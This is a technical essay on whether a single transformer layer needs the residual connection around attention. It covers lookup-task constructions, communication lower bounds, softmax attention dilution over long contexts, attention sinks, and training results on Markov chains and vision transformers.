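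The assumption about query vectors is a bigger problem for language models. Two texts that end in the same token at the same position have identical, and therefore linearly dependent, query vectors at the first layer. The paper's weaker version of the theorem then guarantees only a single example. Image models have the same problem because they often read their answer from a special token that is the same for every image. Mahdavi and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the assumption failed for the embeddings but held after one attention layer. The theorem therefore fits a model's second layer better than its first, so the label shift is weak evidence about one-layer language models.

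### Looking up a value

Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025) give more direct evidence in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*. Their task is to look up an entry in a table. The input describes a function $f$ that assigns a value from 0 to $n-1$ to each key from 0 to $n-1$. The last token is a target key, and the model must output its value. They consider five input formats, shown here for $n = 4$ with $f(0)=2$, $f(1)=2$, $f(2)=3$ and $f(3)=1$. The target is 2, so the correct output is 3.

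| Format | Input before the target |
|---|---|
| 1. Values only, in order of their keys | 2, 2, 3, 1 |
| 2. Key and value in one position, keys in order | (0,2), (1,2), (2,3), (3,1) |
| 3. Key and value in one position, keys in any order | (0,2), (2,3), (1,2), (3,1) |
| 4. Key and value in neighbouring positions, keys in order | 0, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1 |
| 5. Key and value in neighbouring positions, keys in any order | 0, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 |

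For each of the first four formats and every $n$, they construct a one-layer model that is always right. It has one head, vectors of four numbers, no MLP and no residual connection. The bits it needs for each number grow only logarithmically with $n$.

The construction represents each number $k$ as a point on the unit circle at the angle $2\pi k/n$. For $n = 4$, the points for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In format 3, the vector for a pair consists of the key's point followed by the value's point. The vector for the target is its own point followed by two zeros. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep the first two numbers of a vector. $W_V$ moves the last two numbers to the front and puts zeros behind them. The target's query is (−1, 0), which gives these scores:

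| Token | Key vector | Query · key | Value vector (first two numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| (2,3) | (−1, 0) | 1 | (0, −1) |
| (1,2) | (0, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (3,1) | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| target 2 | (−1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't change their order. The construction uses hard attention, and ties go to the leftmost position, so the head attends to (2,3) and outputs (0, −1). The unembedding rows are the four points on the circle, and their dot products with the output are 0, −1, 0 and 1. The highest is for 3, the correct answer.

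The target always ties with the matching pair, because its own key is the same point. The tie does no harm even without the leftmost rule, because the target's value vector is zero. Splitting the weight between the target and the pair halves the output but leaves its direction unchanged. A softmax head can therefore do the same if its scores are large enough. Multiplying the query by 10 is plenty for $n = 4$. For $n = 100$, neighbouring points on the circle have a dot product of 0.998, so the multiplier has to be in the thousands.

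The other formats need little more. Format 2 is a special case of format 3. In format 1, the position embedding supplies the missing key, since the value of key $i$ is always in the same place. The values in format 4 also have fixed places, so the model can use the position embedding instead of the written keys. Without position embeddings, formats 1, 4 and 5 are impossible, because shuffling the input would not change the output.

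The convex hull limit doesn't matter here because the answer is always one of the available value vectors, which are already in the hull. The current token's query selects which one, and the token's own vector contributes nothing else to the answer.

A residual connection would break this model. It would add the target's vector to the output, giving (−1, −1), and the logits for 2 and 3 would tie. This is easy to fix. $W_V$ can leave the value's point in the last two coordinates, where the target's vector has zeros, and the unembedding can use only those coordinates. The model then gives the same answers with or without the connection.

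In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove a related result for deeper models. They consider transformers whose residual connection around attention multiplies its input by a learned matrix, which may be zero, and show that a transformer with ordinary residual connections can compute the same function with at most twice the width and four times the depth. A deep model can therefore cancel a connection it doesn't need, but this isn't evidence that a model can do without one it needs.

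Strobl and colleagues also trained one-layer, one-head models on the task. These models had residual connections, so the experiments test only whether training can find a lookup solution with those connections. Each setting had five runs of up to 10,000 batches of 256 random inputs. The table gives the best accuracy for $n = 100$, in per cent, where guessing scores about 1. The models for formats 1 and 4 used learned position embeddings.

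| Format | 2 numbers per token | 4 numbers per token | 8 numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 18.8 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 19.3 | 99.9 |

In formats 2 and 3 each position holds two tokens, so its vector is twice as long. Two numbers per token are enough for the construction in format 3, but no trained model came close to solving the task with them. This may be partly because the unit circle requires very large scores. Training was unreliable even with eight numbers per token. Runs with the same settings tended either to succeed or to fail, and the average for format 3 was only 24.8%.

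### When keys and values sit apart

Format 5 is much harder for one layer. A value's position contains no information about its key, which is in the previous position and could be anything. The head scores each position from that position's own vector, so it can't pick out the value that follows a matching key.

The format is a version of the induction task, in which a model must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. Strobl and colleagues cite a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if $H d p$ grows at least in proportion to the input length. Here $p$ is the number of bits in each number.

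The proof models the transformer as communication between two people. In Strobl and colleagues' version, Alice knows all the values and Bob knows all the keys. Both know that the target is always 0. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the value of key 0.

Alice's message must sometimes contain at least $n \log_2 n$ bits, because there are $n^n$ possible sequences of values. If every message were shorter, two different sequences would produce the same message. These sequences differ in some position, and key 0 might be the key for that position. Bob would then have to give different answers to the same message, which is impossible.

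A one-layer transformer would let Alice get by with a short message. At the last position, the output of a head before multiplication by $W_O$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{s_j} v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{s_j} \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$. Alice knows the target and therefore the query, so she can work out her own two sums. She sends them to Bob, who adds his and runs the rest of the model. She sends only one vector and one number per head, however many values she holds. With a careful treatment of rounding, the message needs at most $3Hdp$ bits. A model that is always right must therefore satisfy

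$$Hdp \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\, n \log_2 n.$$

The proof assumes that rounding the embeddings and head outputs to $p$ bits doesn't change the model's answers.

Strobl and colleagues define their one-layer models without a residual connection, but the bound also holds with one. The connection adds the last token's vector to the output at the last position. In the proof, Bob knows that token, so he can add its vector and apply any MLP after attention himself, without a longer message from Alice. The same argument applies to the induction task, where whoever finishes the computation also holds the last token. On this kind of task, the residual connection cannot make up for a missing second layer.

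The bound is close to the best possible. Strobl and colleagues construct a one-layer softmax model for format 5 with one head, vectors of $2n + 2$ numbers and $p$ proportional to $\log n$. Each position $j$ gets the score $\ln(t_j + 1)$, where $t_j$ is the number written there, so its attention weight is $(t_j + 1)/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $t_i + 1$ over all positions $i$. The value vectors put each weight in its own coordinate, so the output lists all the weights in order. One of the keys is always 0, so the smallest weight is $1/S$, and an MLP can recover every token and look up the answer. Again there is no residual connection around attention, but the target still reaches the MLP because the head attends to every position, including its own.

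This method depends on softmax. The researchers prove that for $n \ge 4$, no one-layer model with hard attention can solve format 5, whatever its size.

In training, one-layer models handled format 5 only for small $n$. With vectors of 32 numbers, the best of five runs scored:

| Number of keys | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
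| 20 | 69.8% | 100.0% |

The model can't have succeeded with 10 keys by memorising the inputs, because there are about 130 trillion possible inputs of that size and training used at most 2.56 million. The lower bound doesn't explain the failure with 20 keys. If each number has 32 bits, the bound rules out a one-head model of width 32 only above about 360 keys. Strobl and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in their experiments may have been too small, since their construction needs much larger ones. Wider vectors did not help. At width 200, the one-layer models did no better than guessing for any of the four sizes.

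A hand-built two-layer model solves format 5 for every $n$ with one head per layer and vectors of seven numbers. Its first layer has a residual connection, so it can copy each key into the next position while keeping the value already there. Key and value then share a position, as in format 3, and the second layer can look up the answer. The connection is useful here because a second attention layer follows.

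### Universal approximation

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) make the broadest claim for one-layer models. In *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, they prove that a single attention layer with one head, between two feed-forward networks, can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, provided that reordering the input vectors reorders the function's outputs in the same way. Position embeddings extend the result to functions that depend on order.

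Kajitsuka and Sato include the residual connection in their definition of attention and use it in their proof, so this theorem does not show that the connection is unnecessary. For any current token, the head produces a number that differs between input sequences. The connection adds the current token's own vector. Together they give every combination of token and sequence its own vector, which the second feed-forward network can map to the right output. Without the connection, the head's output would also have to distinguish between different current tokens.

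The theorem still holds without the residual connection around attention if the model has two heads. The first feed-forward network reduces the inputs to finitely many vectors, and it could give them all the same length. Each vector's dot product with itself would then be higher than with any other, so a second head with large enough scores could attend almost entirely to copies of the current token and pass its vector on. Liu and colleagues imitate the connection in the same way, but their method needs position embeddings. Kajitsuka and Sato's proof doesn't show whether one head is enough.

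The theorem needs only one head, which can be very narrow, but it is consistent with the communication bound. That bound counts bits, so it allows a narrow one-head model to solve format 5 if its numbers are precise enough. The theorem's proof guarantees only a tiny distance between the vectors that the second network must tell apart. This guaranteed distance shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the number of distinct token vectors. With 100 distinct vectors, it is smaller than $e^{-100{,}000{,}000}$, and representing such a difference takes more than 100 million bits.

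## Whether one head can keep the current token and read the others

Without the residual connection, a single head must both carry the current token's vector to the output and collect any information needed from the other tokens. The two views differ on whether one head can do both. The answer depends largely on how long the context is and how large the attention scores can get.

### Predicting from the current token alone

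In the simplest task, the model has to predict the next token from the current one alone, so a bigram table is enough. With the residual connection, the head's value matrix can be zero, so that the head adds nothing and the direct path gives the right prediction at every length.

Without the connection, the head has to attend to the current token. Take a context of $n$ tokens in which $n-1$ copies of *a* come before a single *b*. The model should predict C after *a* and D after *b*. If *b*'s attention score is higher than each *a*'s by $s$, the lower bound given earlier for a copying head is exact, and *b* gets the weight

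$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1},$$

and the head outputs a mixture of the two value vectors, $w\,v_b + (1-w)\,v_a$, multiplied by $W_O$. For a weight of 0.99, $s$ must equal $\ln 99 + \ln(n-1)$.

| Context length $n$ | $s$ for a weight of 0.5 | $s$ for a weight of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

If $s$ stays at 6.8, the weight of *b* falls from 99% among 10 tokens to 90% among 100, 47% among 1,000 and 0.09% among a million. At a million tokens, the output is almost the same as it would be after another *a*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that one relevant token among $N-1$ irrelevant ones needs a score advantage of order $\ln N$.

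Half the weight is enough for the right prediction if the two tokens' votes are equally strong. Making *b*'s votes stronger helps *b* among many *a*'s, but it hurts *a* among many *b*'s. Suppose *a*'s column of the OV table favours C by $\alpha$ and *b*'s favours D by $\beta$, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be their score advantages when they are the current token. An attention-only model whose values don't depend on position gets both contexts right only if

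$$e^{s_b}\beta > (n-1)\,\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad e^{s_a}\alpha > (n-1)\,\beta.$$

Multiplying the two conditions gives $s_a + s_b > 2\ln(n-1)$, whatever the OV table contains.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, derive the same threshold for a model that must report whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. In their one-layer version, the other symbols can together outweigh the first one once its score advantage is $\ln(n-1)$ or less. Transformers they trained on this task with strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Those models had residual connections, but at the output position the connection carries a special classification token, not the first symbol.

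### How large the scores can get

A one-layer model with a finite vocabulary and no position information can produce only finitely many different attention scores, so the scores are bounded. They stay bounded with rotary embeddings, because rotating a query or key doesn't change its length. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, every attention weight in a context of $n$ tokens lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. They extend this to every softmax head in a deep transformer with a finite set of input vectors. With fixed parameters, no such head can stay focused on one token as the context grows.

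Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves a related result for transformers with residual connections. Changing one earlier symbol changes the final output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, but a symbol's influence at its own position need not shrink, because the residual connection carries it there directly. Without that connection, replacing the final *b* with *a* in the example changes the head's output by $w(v_b - v_a)$, multiplied by $W_O$. This change also shrinks like $1/n$, so the current token has no more lasting influence than any other. In a more varied context, the current token could still change the output through its query, but here all the other tokens have the same value vector, so redistributing attention among them has no effect.

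Veličković and colleagues also measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the heads of two Google language models, using about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7. A head with a difference of 5.7 can give one token out of 4,000 at most 7% of its weight, even if all the others have the lowest score. A head with a difference of 14.8 can give that token over 99.8%. These models have residual connections, so training put little pressure on their heads to single out the current token.

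The context of repeated *a*'s is also a worst case. If values don't depend on position, every copy of *b* has the same value vector, so the head can attend to all of them. When *b* makes up a fraction $f$ of the context, its copies together get the weight

$$\frac{f e^s}{f e^s + 1 - f},$$

which doesn't depend on $n$. A token that makes up 1% of the text needs an advantage of 9.2 for a combined weight of 99%, at any length. The problem is with tokens that become a smaller and smaller share of the text, such as a name that occurs once.

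So if the context can grow without limit but the scores are bounded, no head can replace the connection, even on this task. If the context has a maximum length, one head can replace it to any desired accuracy. The required advantage also grows slowly with context length, increasing by a factor of 2.7 from 10 tokens to a million.

### Sharper attention

One way to keep the weight from falling is to make the scores grow with the context. Chiang and Cholak multiply every score by $\ln n$, which turns the weight of *b* into

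$$w = \frac{n^s}{n^s + n - 1}.$$

If $s$ is below 1, the weight still falls to zero as the string gets longer. At $s = 1$ it approaches one half, and above 1 it approaches 1. With $s = 2$, the weight is 99% for 100 tokens and 99.9% for 1,000. With this change, all the models they trained on short strings classified strings of length 1,000 perfectly. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the change raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 when they trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, but made no significant difference when the training and test lengths matched.

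The right multiplier depends on the other scores. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives it from the number of tokens that score within a given distance of the highest. In the example, all the *a*'s are the same distance below *b*, and the critical multiplier is $\ln n$ divided by that distance. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is the critical scale for scores drawn from a normal distribution. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) studies random tokens that get ever closer to the query as the context grows, which requires the multiplier to be a power of $n$. Tokens can't keep getting closer in a one-layer model with a finite vocabulary and no position information in its keys, because there is a smallest non-zero distance between scores.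 For such a model, scaling by $\ln n$ is enough to solve the bigram task at every length without the residual connection, if each token's query scores its own key highest by a wide enough margin.

Hard attention solves the task more simply, since any positive advantage gives *b* all the weight. But a head that gives all its weight to the current token reads nothing else. It can read another token instead, or average several tokens with tied scores, but it can't give 70% of its weight to the current token and 30% to an earlier one. Veličković and colleagues also note that large transformers trained with hard attention tend to work poorly.

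Sparse attention can either select one token or mix several. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding more tokens that get zero weight doesn't change the other weights. With $\alpha = 2$, a score advantage of 1 gives *b* all the weight at any length, while smaller differences still produce mixtures. This supports the view that a single layer loses little without the residual connection, but for sparse attention rather than the softmax attention most transformers use.

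### One table for both jobs

Even if the head can focus on the current token, doing so leaves less weight for the others. If the current token gets 99%, all the others share 1%. The head could divide its weight equally between the current token and one relevant earlier token, and larger value vectors could make up for the halving. But the current token's share would still vary with the context. If three earlier tokens scored as highly as the current one, its share would fall from a half to a quarter. With the residual connection, the current token's vector always enters the sum with a coefficient of 1.

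The OV table is a more basic problem. Each token $t$ has a column $V(t)$ in that table and a column $B(t)$ in the bigram table. The residual connection adds $B(t)$ only for the current token. Without it, in an attention-only model whose values don't depend on position, every occurrence of $t$ adds only a multiple of $V(t)$ to the logits, whether it is the current token or an earlier one.

Without the residual connection, the head can attend only to the first token at the first position, so the logits there are $V(t_1)$. If a text can begin with any token, each token's column of the OV table must therefore hold the prediction for a text that consists of that token alone. At every later position, the head can only average these one-token predictions. For an earlier "ham" to raise the score of another "ham", the model must also raise the score of "ham" straight after an opening "ham". With the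 connection, the first position fixes only the sum $B(t) + V(t)$, so the OV table can copy words while the bigram table cancels the unwanted repetition. Adding a start token to every text loosens the constraint on a model without the connection, but a token's current and earlier occurrences still contribute multiples of the same column.

Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, study the extreme case of a one-head model without a residual connection, where attention to a token contributes only to the probability of outputting that same token. The total attention weight on a token's occurrences is the probability that the model outputs that token next. If the current token occurs only once, a weight of 0.99 on it means the model repeats it with 99% probability.

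The shared table does no harm when the current token only selects what the head reads. In the lookup models of Strobl and colleagues, the target's value vector is zero, so the target receives attention weight but adds nothing to the head's output. The problem arises when a token must affect the prediction one way as the current token and another way as part of the context, as in most text.

Trained models provide indirect evidence of this competition. Zhai removed the current token's value direction from each head's output, and the benefit grew as the training sequences lengthened from 512 to 16,384 tokens. But all these models had residual connections, so the experiment shows only that heads do better without keeping the current token when a residual connection keeps it.

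### Three remedies

A second head, a start token and an MLP each address a different part of the problem:

| Addition | Can the current token have its own table? | What happens as the context grows, with bounded scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Second head | Yes, but the head's width limits its rank | The current token's weight still falls |
| Start token | No | The current token's weight still falls |
| MLP after attention | In effect, if the mixture reveals the current token | The MLP can compensate up to a fixed length |

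With two heads, one can attend to the current token while the other reads the context, as in the construction that Liu and colleagues use to imitate the residual connection. Each head has its own OV table, so the two jobs no longer conflict. A head's width still limits the rank of its table, as it did for the copying head. In the standard design, described in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026), each of two heads has width $d/2$, so the current token's table has rank at most $d/2$, compared with $d$ for the direct path.

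A low-rank table limits the possible probabilities more than it limits the top prediction. If each token is a point on a circle, as in the lookup models, a table of rank two can put any chosen next token first after each current token. With 100 tokens, the chosen token's score is only 0.002 above the next highest before scaling, and the runners-up are always its neighbours on the circle. A second head is therefore a good replacement when only the top prediction matters, but a narrow head can't reproduce most bigram tables.

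Many models put the same special token at the start of every text. If this start token's value vector is zero, a head can write almost nothing by putting nearly all its attention there. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require this. In the paper's task, a single attention layer without a residual connection must output the average of the tokens so far at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. As the error approaches zero, the start token's weight must approach 1 at every non-trigger position, except on a vanishingly small share of inputs. One-head models trained on sequences of 16 tokens behaved this way. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which lets all the weights be zero at once, removed the need to attend to the start token.

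Without the residual connection, a zero output gives every possible next token the same score, so writing nothing is useful only if the prediction comes from somewhere else. Nor does the start token increase the current token's relative weight, because it reduces the weights on *a* and *b* by the same proportion and leaves their ratio at $n-1$ to $e^s$.

With the residual connection and a start token, the MLP can make predictions that need only the current token, while the head reads earlier tokens when they are needed. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a model with one layer, one head and residual connections on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current one, but after three trigger characters the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The head learned to attend to that character at triggers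 and to the start token elsewhere. Setting the head's output to zero did not affect predictions after non-trigger characters, because the MLP made them from the current token's vector, which it received through the residual connection.

Even here, a softmax head can't stay completely silent. In a simplified model, Guo and colleagues let the MLP read the current token $v$ directly. If the start token's value is zero, the logits after an ordinary character are

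$$\log p_v + \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha} + M}\, e_k,$$

where $p_v$ holds the correct probabilities, $\alpha$ is the start token's score and the other scores are zero. Character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times among the $M$ characters after the start token and votes for itself with strength $\xi_k$; the vector $e_k$ has a 1 for that character and zeros elsewhere. With $\alpha = 10$, the start token has 99.5% of the weight among 100 characters but only 18% among 100,000. So a head that must sometimes read and sometimes stay silent faces the same logarithmic requirement with the connection as without it. The difference is in how it fails. The head's unwanted votes grow towards a fixed average, but the term $\log p_v$ keeps its full size. Without the connection, the current token's own contribution disappears.

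**An MLP.** The weight on *b* never reaches zero, so in principle an MLP can recover *b* from the mixture. Suppose the head favours its own position by $s$ and treats all the others equally. Let the value of *a* be 0 and that of *b* be 1, let $k$ be the number of earlier *b*'s, and let $y$ be 1 if the current token is *b* and 0 if it is *a*. The head outputs

$$z = \frac{k + e^s y}{n - 1 + e^s}.$$

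The current token counts as much as $e^s$ earlier ones. If $e^s = 2$, the sequences "b b a" and "a a b" both give $z = 0.5$, so no MLP can tell from $z$ which token came last. If $e^s = 2.5$, every combination of $k$ and $y$ gives a different $z$, so an MLP can recover the current token. But for 1,000 tokens, some of these values are only 0.0005 apart, and an MLP with one hidden layer needs nearly 2,000 ReLU units for that length alone. One threshold is enough if $e^s > n-1$, but $s$ must then exceed $\ln(n-1)$, the same logarithmic requirement as before.

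Liu and colleagues use a similar method to determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s with a single layer. Attention averages the symbols, and the MLP computes the parity from that average. A fixed ReLU MLP can amplify differences only by a limited factor, so it can't compensate for a signal that keeps shrinking like $1/n$. Chiang and Cholak show that layer normalization can amplify such a signal at any length if it divides by the exact standard deviation of the vector's entries. Real implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which limits the amplification again. The MLP is therefore a reason to think that a single layer loses little, but only when the context has a maximum length and the MLP is large and precise enough for that length.

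### When the head can't see the current token

All of this assumes that the head can attend to the current token. Ildiz and colleagues also analyse cross-attention, in which the current token supplies the query but is not among the keys. The current token can then affect the output only by changing how the head mixes the other tokens.

If only one key is visible, its token gets a weight of 1 for every query, as in the decoder that couldn't count. Without the residual connection around attention, the output then can't depend on the current token. Larger scores, hard attention, more heads and a later MLP don't change this. The same is true for any number of visible tokens if their value vectors are identical, as with $n-1$ copies of *a*.

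A start token does help in this case, because it adds a second key. The current token's query can then split the weight between the start token and the visible token differently for each current token, and an MLP can in principle identify the current token from that split. With one key and no start token, the residual connection carries information about the current token that no head can carry, whatever the sequence length or the size of the scores. This case doesn't arise in ordinary causal self-attention after the first position, because the head can always see the current token and at least one earlier one.

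## What training does with and without the residual connection

Even if one head can carry the current token and read the others, training may not produce weights that do both. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, and it can stop far from the best weights. So removing the residual connection could hurt a one-layer model even on a task the model can represent. The evidence comes from a detailed study of one-layer models that all have the connection, and from attempts to train deep transformers without it.

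### A task that needs only the current token

In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on random sequences of 0s and 1s, where a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$ and a 1 by a 0 with probability $q$. Each symbol depends only on the one before, which makes the sequence a first-order Markov chain. In the long run, the fraction of 1s is $p/(p+q)$, called the stationary frequency. A model that ignores its input can do no better than predict this frequency every time.

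The model has one layer, with one attention head and an MLP, and a residual connection around each. Because there are only two symbols, a single embedding vector $e$ is enough. The input at position $n$ is $x_n e + p_n$, where $x_n$ is 0 or 1 and $p_n$ is the position vector. The logit for a 1 is the dot product of the model's final vector with an output vector $a$, plus a number $b$. With weight tying, $a = e$.

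To prove that the model can predict perfectly, the researchers set $W_O = 0$. The head then outputs nothing, and the residual connection delivers the current symbol unchanged. If $p + q < 1$, they switch off the MLP as well, which leaves a logit of $x_n\|e\|^2 + e \cdot p_n + b$ in the tied model. This gives the right probability after both symbols if

$$\|e\|^2 = \ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq} \quad\text{and}\quad e \cdot p_n + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

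For $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, $\|e\|^2$ is 2.23. If $p + q > 1$, the first equation would make $\|e\|^2$ negative, which is impossible, so the proof uses the MLP to lower the logit after a 1. The attention head outputs zero in both cases. Without the residual connection around attention, the same weights would send the MLP a vector of zeros at every position, and the model could predict only a constant.

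### What the trained model computes

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, training also reduced the head's output to almost zero. Makkuva and colleagues used tied embeddings, vectors of four numbers and sequences of 1,024 symbols. Over five runs, the length of the head's output averaged about 0.01 of the length of the vector after the first addition, and the loss reached its theoretical minimum. So when information about the current symbol could pass through either the head or the residual connection, the trained model relied on the residual connection. This result is weak evidence of how much heads contribute on other data, because here no earlier symbol could improve the prediction.

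The researchers then derived a closed-form prediction, a formula that gives the model's output without running it. They dropped the head's tiny contribution and found that the remaining weights had a simple structure. The embedding is $s\,v$ and every position vector is close to $t\,v$, where $v$ is a list of +1s and −1s. The MLP's two matrices are close to rank one and also built from $v$, so every vector in the model is a multiple of $v$ and the whole computation reduces to arithmetic on one number:

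$$\text{logit}_n = s\,d\,(s x_n + t)\,\big(1 + w^2 d\, k_n\big) + b.$$

Here $d = 4$, $w$ is the size of the MLP's weights, and $k_n$ is the number of hidden units that are active. Five of the 16 units respond to a 1 and the other 11 to a 0. The averages over the five runs were $s = 0.3618$, $t = -0.1539$, $w = 0.3264$ and $b = -0.1229$. Splitting the formula into its parts gives:

| Current symbol | Direct path | MLP | $b$ | Logit | Predicted probability of a 1 | True probability |
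|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.641 | −0.123 | 0.819 | 0.694 | 0.7 |
| 0 | −0.223 | −1.044 | −0.123 | −1.390 | 0.199 | 0.2 |

The predictions are almost exactly right, but the trained model differs from the one in the proof. The MLP contributes two to five times as much to the logit as the direct path, so the residual connection around attention matters here mainly because it brings the current symbol to the MLP, as it did in the one-layer model that Guo and colleagues trained on characters. The formula uses averaged weights, so it describes a typical solution rather than any single trained model.

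### How tied embeddings trap training

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the same tied model usually failed. Its predictions settled at the stationary frequency, whatever the current symbol was. (Losses are in nats, computed from the chain's probabilities.)

| | $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 after a 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a 1 after a 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
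| Stationary frequency of 1s | 0.400 | 0.385 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.545 | 0.619 |
| Loss from always predicting the stationary frequency | 0.673 | 0.666 |
| Result of training with tied embeddings | lowest loss | usually stationary frequency |
| Result of training without tying | lowest loss | lowest loss |

In the failed models, the output vector had shrunk to a length of about 0.01. The input could change the logit by only about 0.04, so the prediction depended almost entirely on $b$. Makkuva and colleagues prove that whenever $p + q > 1$, the tied model has a local minimum of this kind, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

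The direct path explains why. At this point $e$, $W_O$ and the MLP's output matrix are all zero. If $e$ grows slightly, the direct path adds $\|e\|^2$ to the logit after a 1. This is never negative, so it always makes a 1 more likely to follow a 1. When $p + q > 1$, a 1 is *less* likely after a 1 than after a 0, so the change makes the predictions worse. The head or the MLP could reverse the effect, but near this point their contributions to the difference between the two symbols are of order $\|e\|^2$ times the size of their own output matrices, which are also near zero. (The published proof checks only straight lines away from the point, which isn't quite sufficient, but this comparison of sizes closes the gap.)

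When $p + q < 1$, the direct path pushes in the right direction, and training always succeeded. Without tying, $a \cdot e$ can be negative, so the loss can decrease from the same point. Models with two or more layers also escaped, after their loss plateaued at the value for the stationary frequency.

In the tied model, the residual connection provides the solution but also creates the point where training can get stuck. Removing the connection around attention would remove the $\|e\|^2$ term and leave the head's contribution. $W_O$ can give that contribution either sign, so some small change would lower the loss whenever $p + q \neq 1$. But the contribution is a product of three small quantities, so training might leave the point very slowly. Makkuva and colleagues gave all their models the connection, so their experiments don't test this.

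The researchers also tried a chain in which the next symbol depends on the previous symbol, not the current one. One-layer models then predicted the stationary frequency even for $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, with or without tying, and extra layers did not help. Training succeeded when they let the head see only the most recent symbols. One layer learned the task with a window of 40 symbols but not with 100.

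The direct path carries the wrong symbol in this task, but the residual connection can still be useful. With a window of two, the head can attend equally to both symbols and multiply their average by −2. The layer's output is then

$$x_n - (x_n + x_{n-1}) = -x_{n-1},$$

which no longer contains the current symbol. With a window of 100, the head has to pick out one position among many. The researchers don't construct weights that solve this version, so the failure could be due to training or to what the model can represent.

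### Why attention trains badly on its own

Deep transformers without residual connections are hard to train. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports the first successful attempts, which needed about five times as much training as standard language models to reach the same training loss. The difficulty comes mostly from attention. In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer vision transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. Removing the connections around the MLPs in every layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2%, while removing those around attention lowered it by about 22%. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the model failed to train without the attention connections. The accuracy of ConvMixer, a similar network that uses convolutions instead of attention to combine patches, changed by less than 0.2% without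 its connections. Removing the connections from a single block does less damage. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found a drop of 4% for blocks in the middle of the network.

Ji and colleagues explain the difference using the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. It measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. Gradient descent trains a badly conditioned network slowly, because a step small enough for the steepest direction of the loss makes almost no progress in the flattest.

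Their argument starts with one attention block without softmax. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, the block's output is

$$X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top X W_V.$$

$X$ appears three times, so the condition number of the output can be as large as a constant times the cube of the condition number of $X$. In an MLP without its nonlinear function, $X$ appears only once.

Suppose all the weight matrices are the identity and $X$ has singular values of 10 and 0.1, a ratio of 100. The attention output then has singular values of 1,000 and 0.001, a ratio of a million. Adding $X$ gives 1,010 and 0.101, a ratio of 10,000, because it hardly changes the large value but multiplies the small one by about 100. In the trained ViT-Tiny, which used softmax, Ji and colleagues measured condition numbers of up to about a million for the attention output alone and around a thousand after the input was added.

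The measurements are better evidence than the proof, because the proof only gives an upper bound on how bad the conditioning can get, and the actual conditioning may be better. The researchers treat the constant as close to 1 for random weights, but the condition number of a random square matrix typically grows with its size. They also assume without proof that the conditioning of a block's output indicates how easily the network trains.

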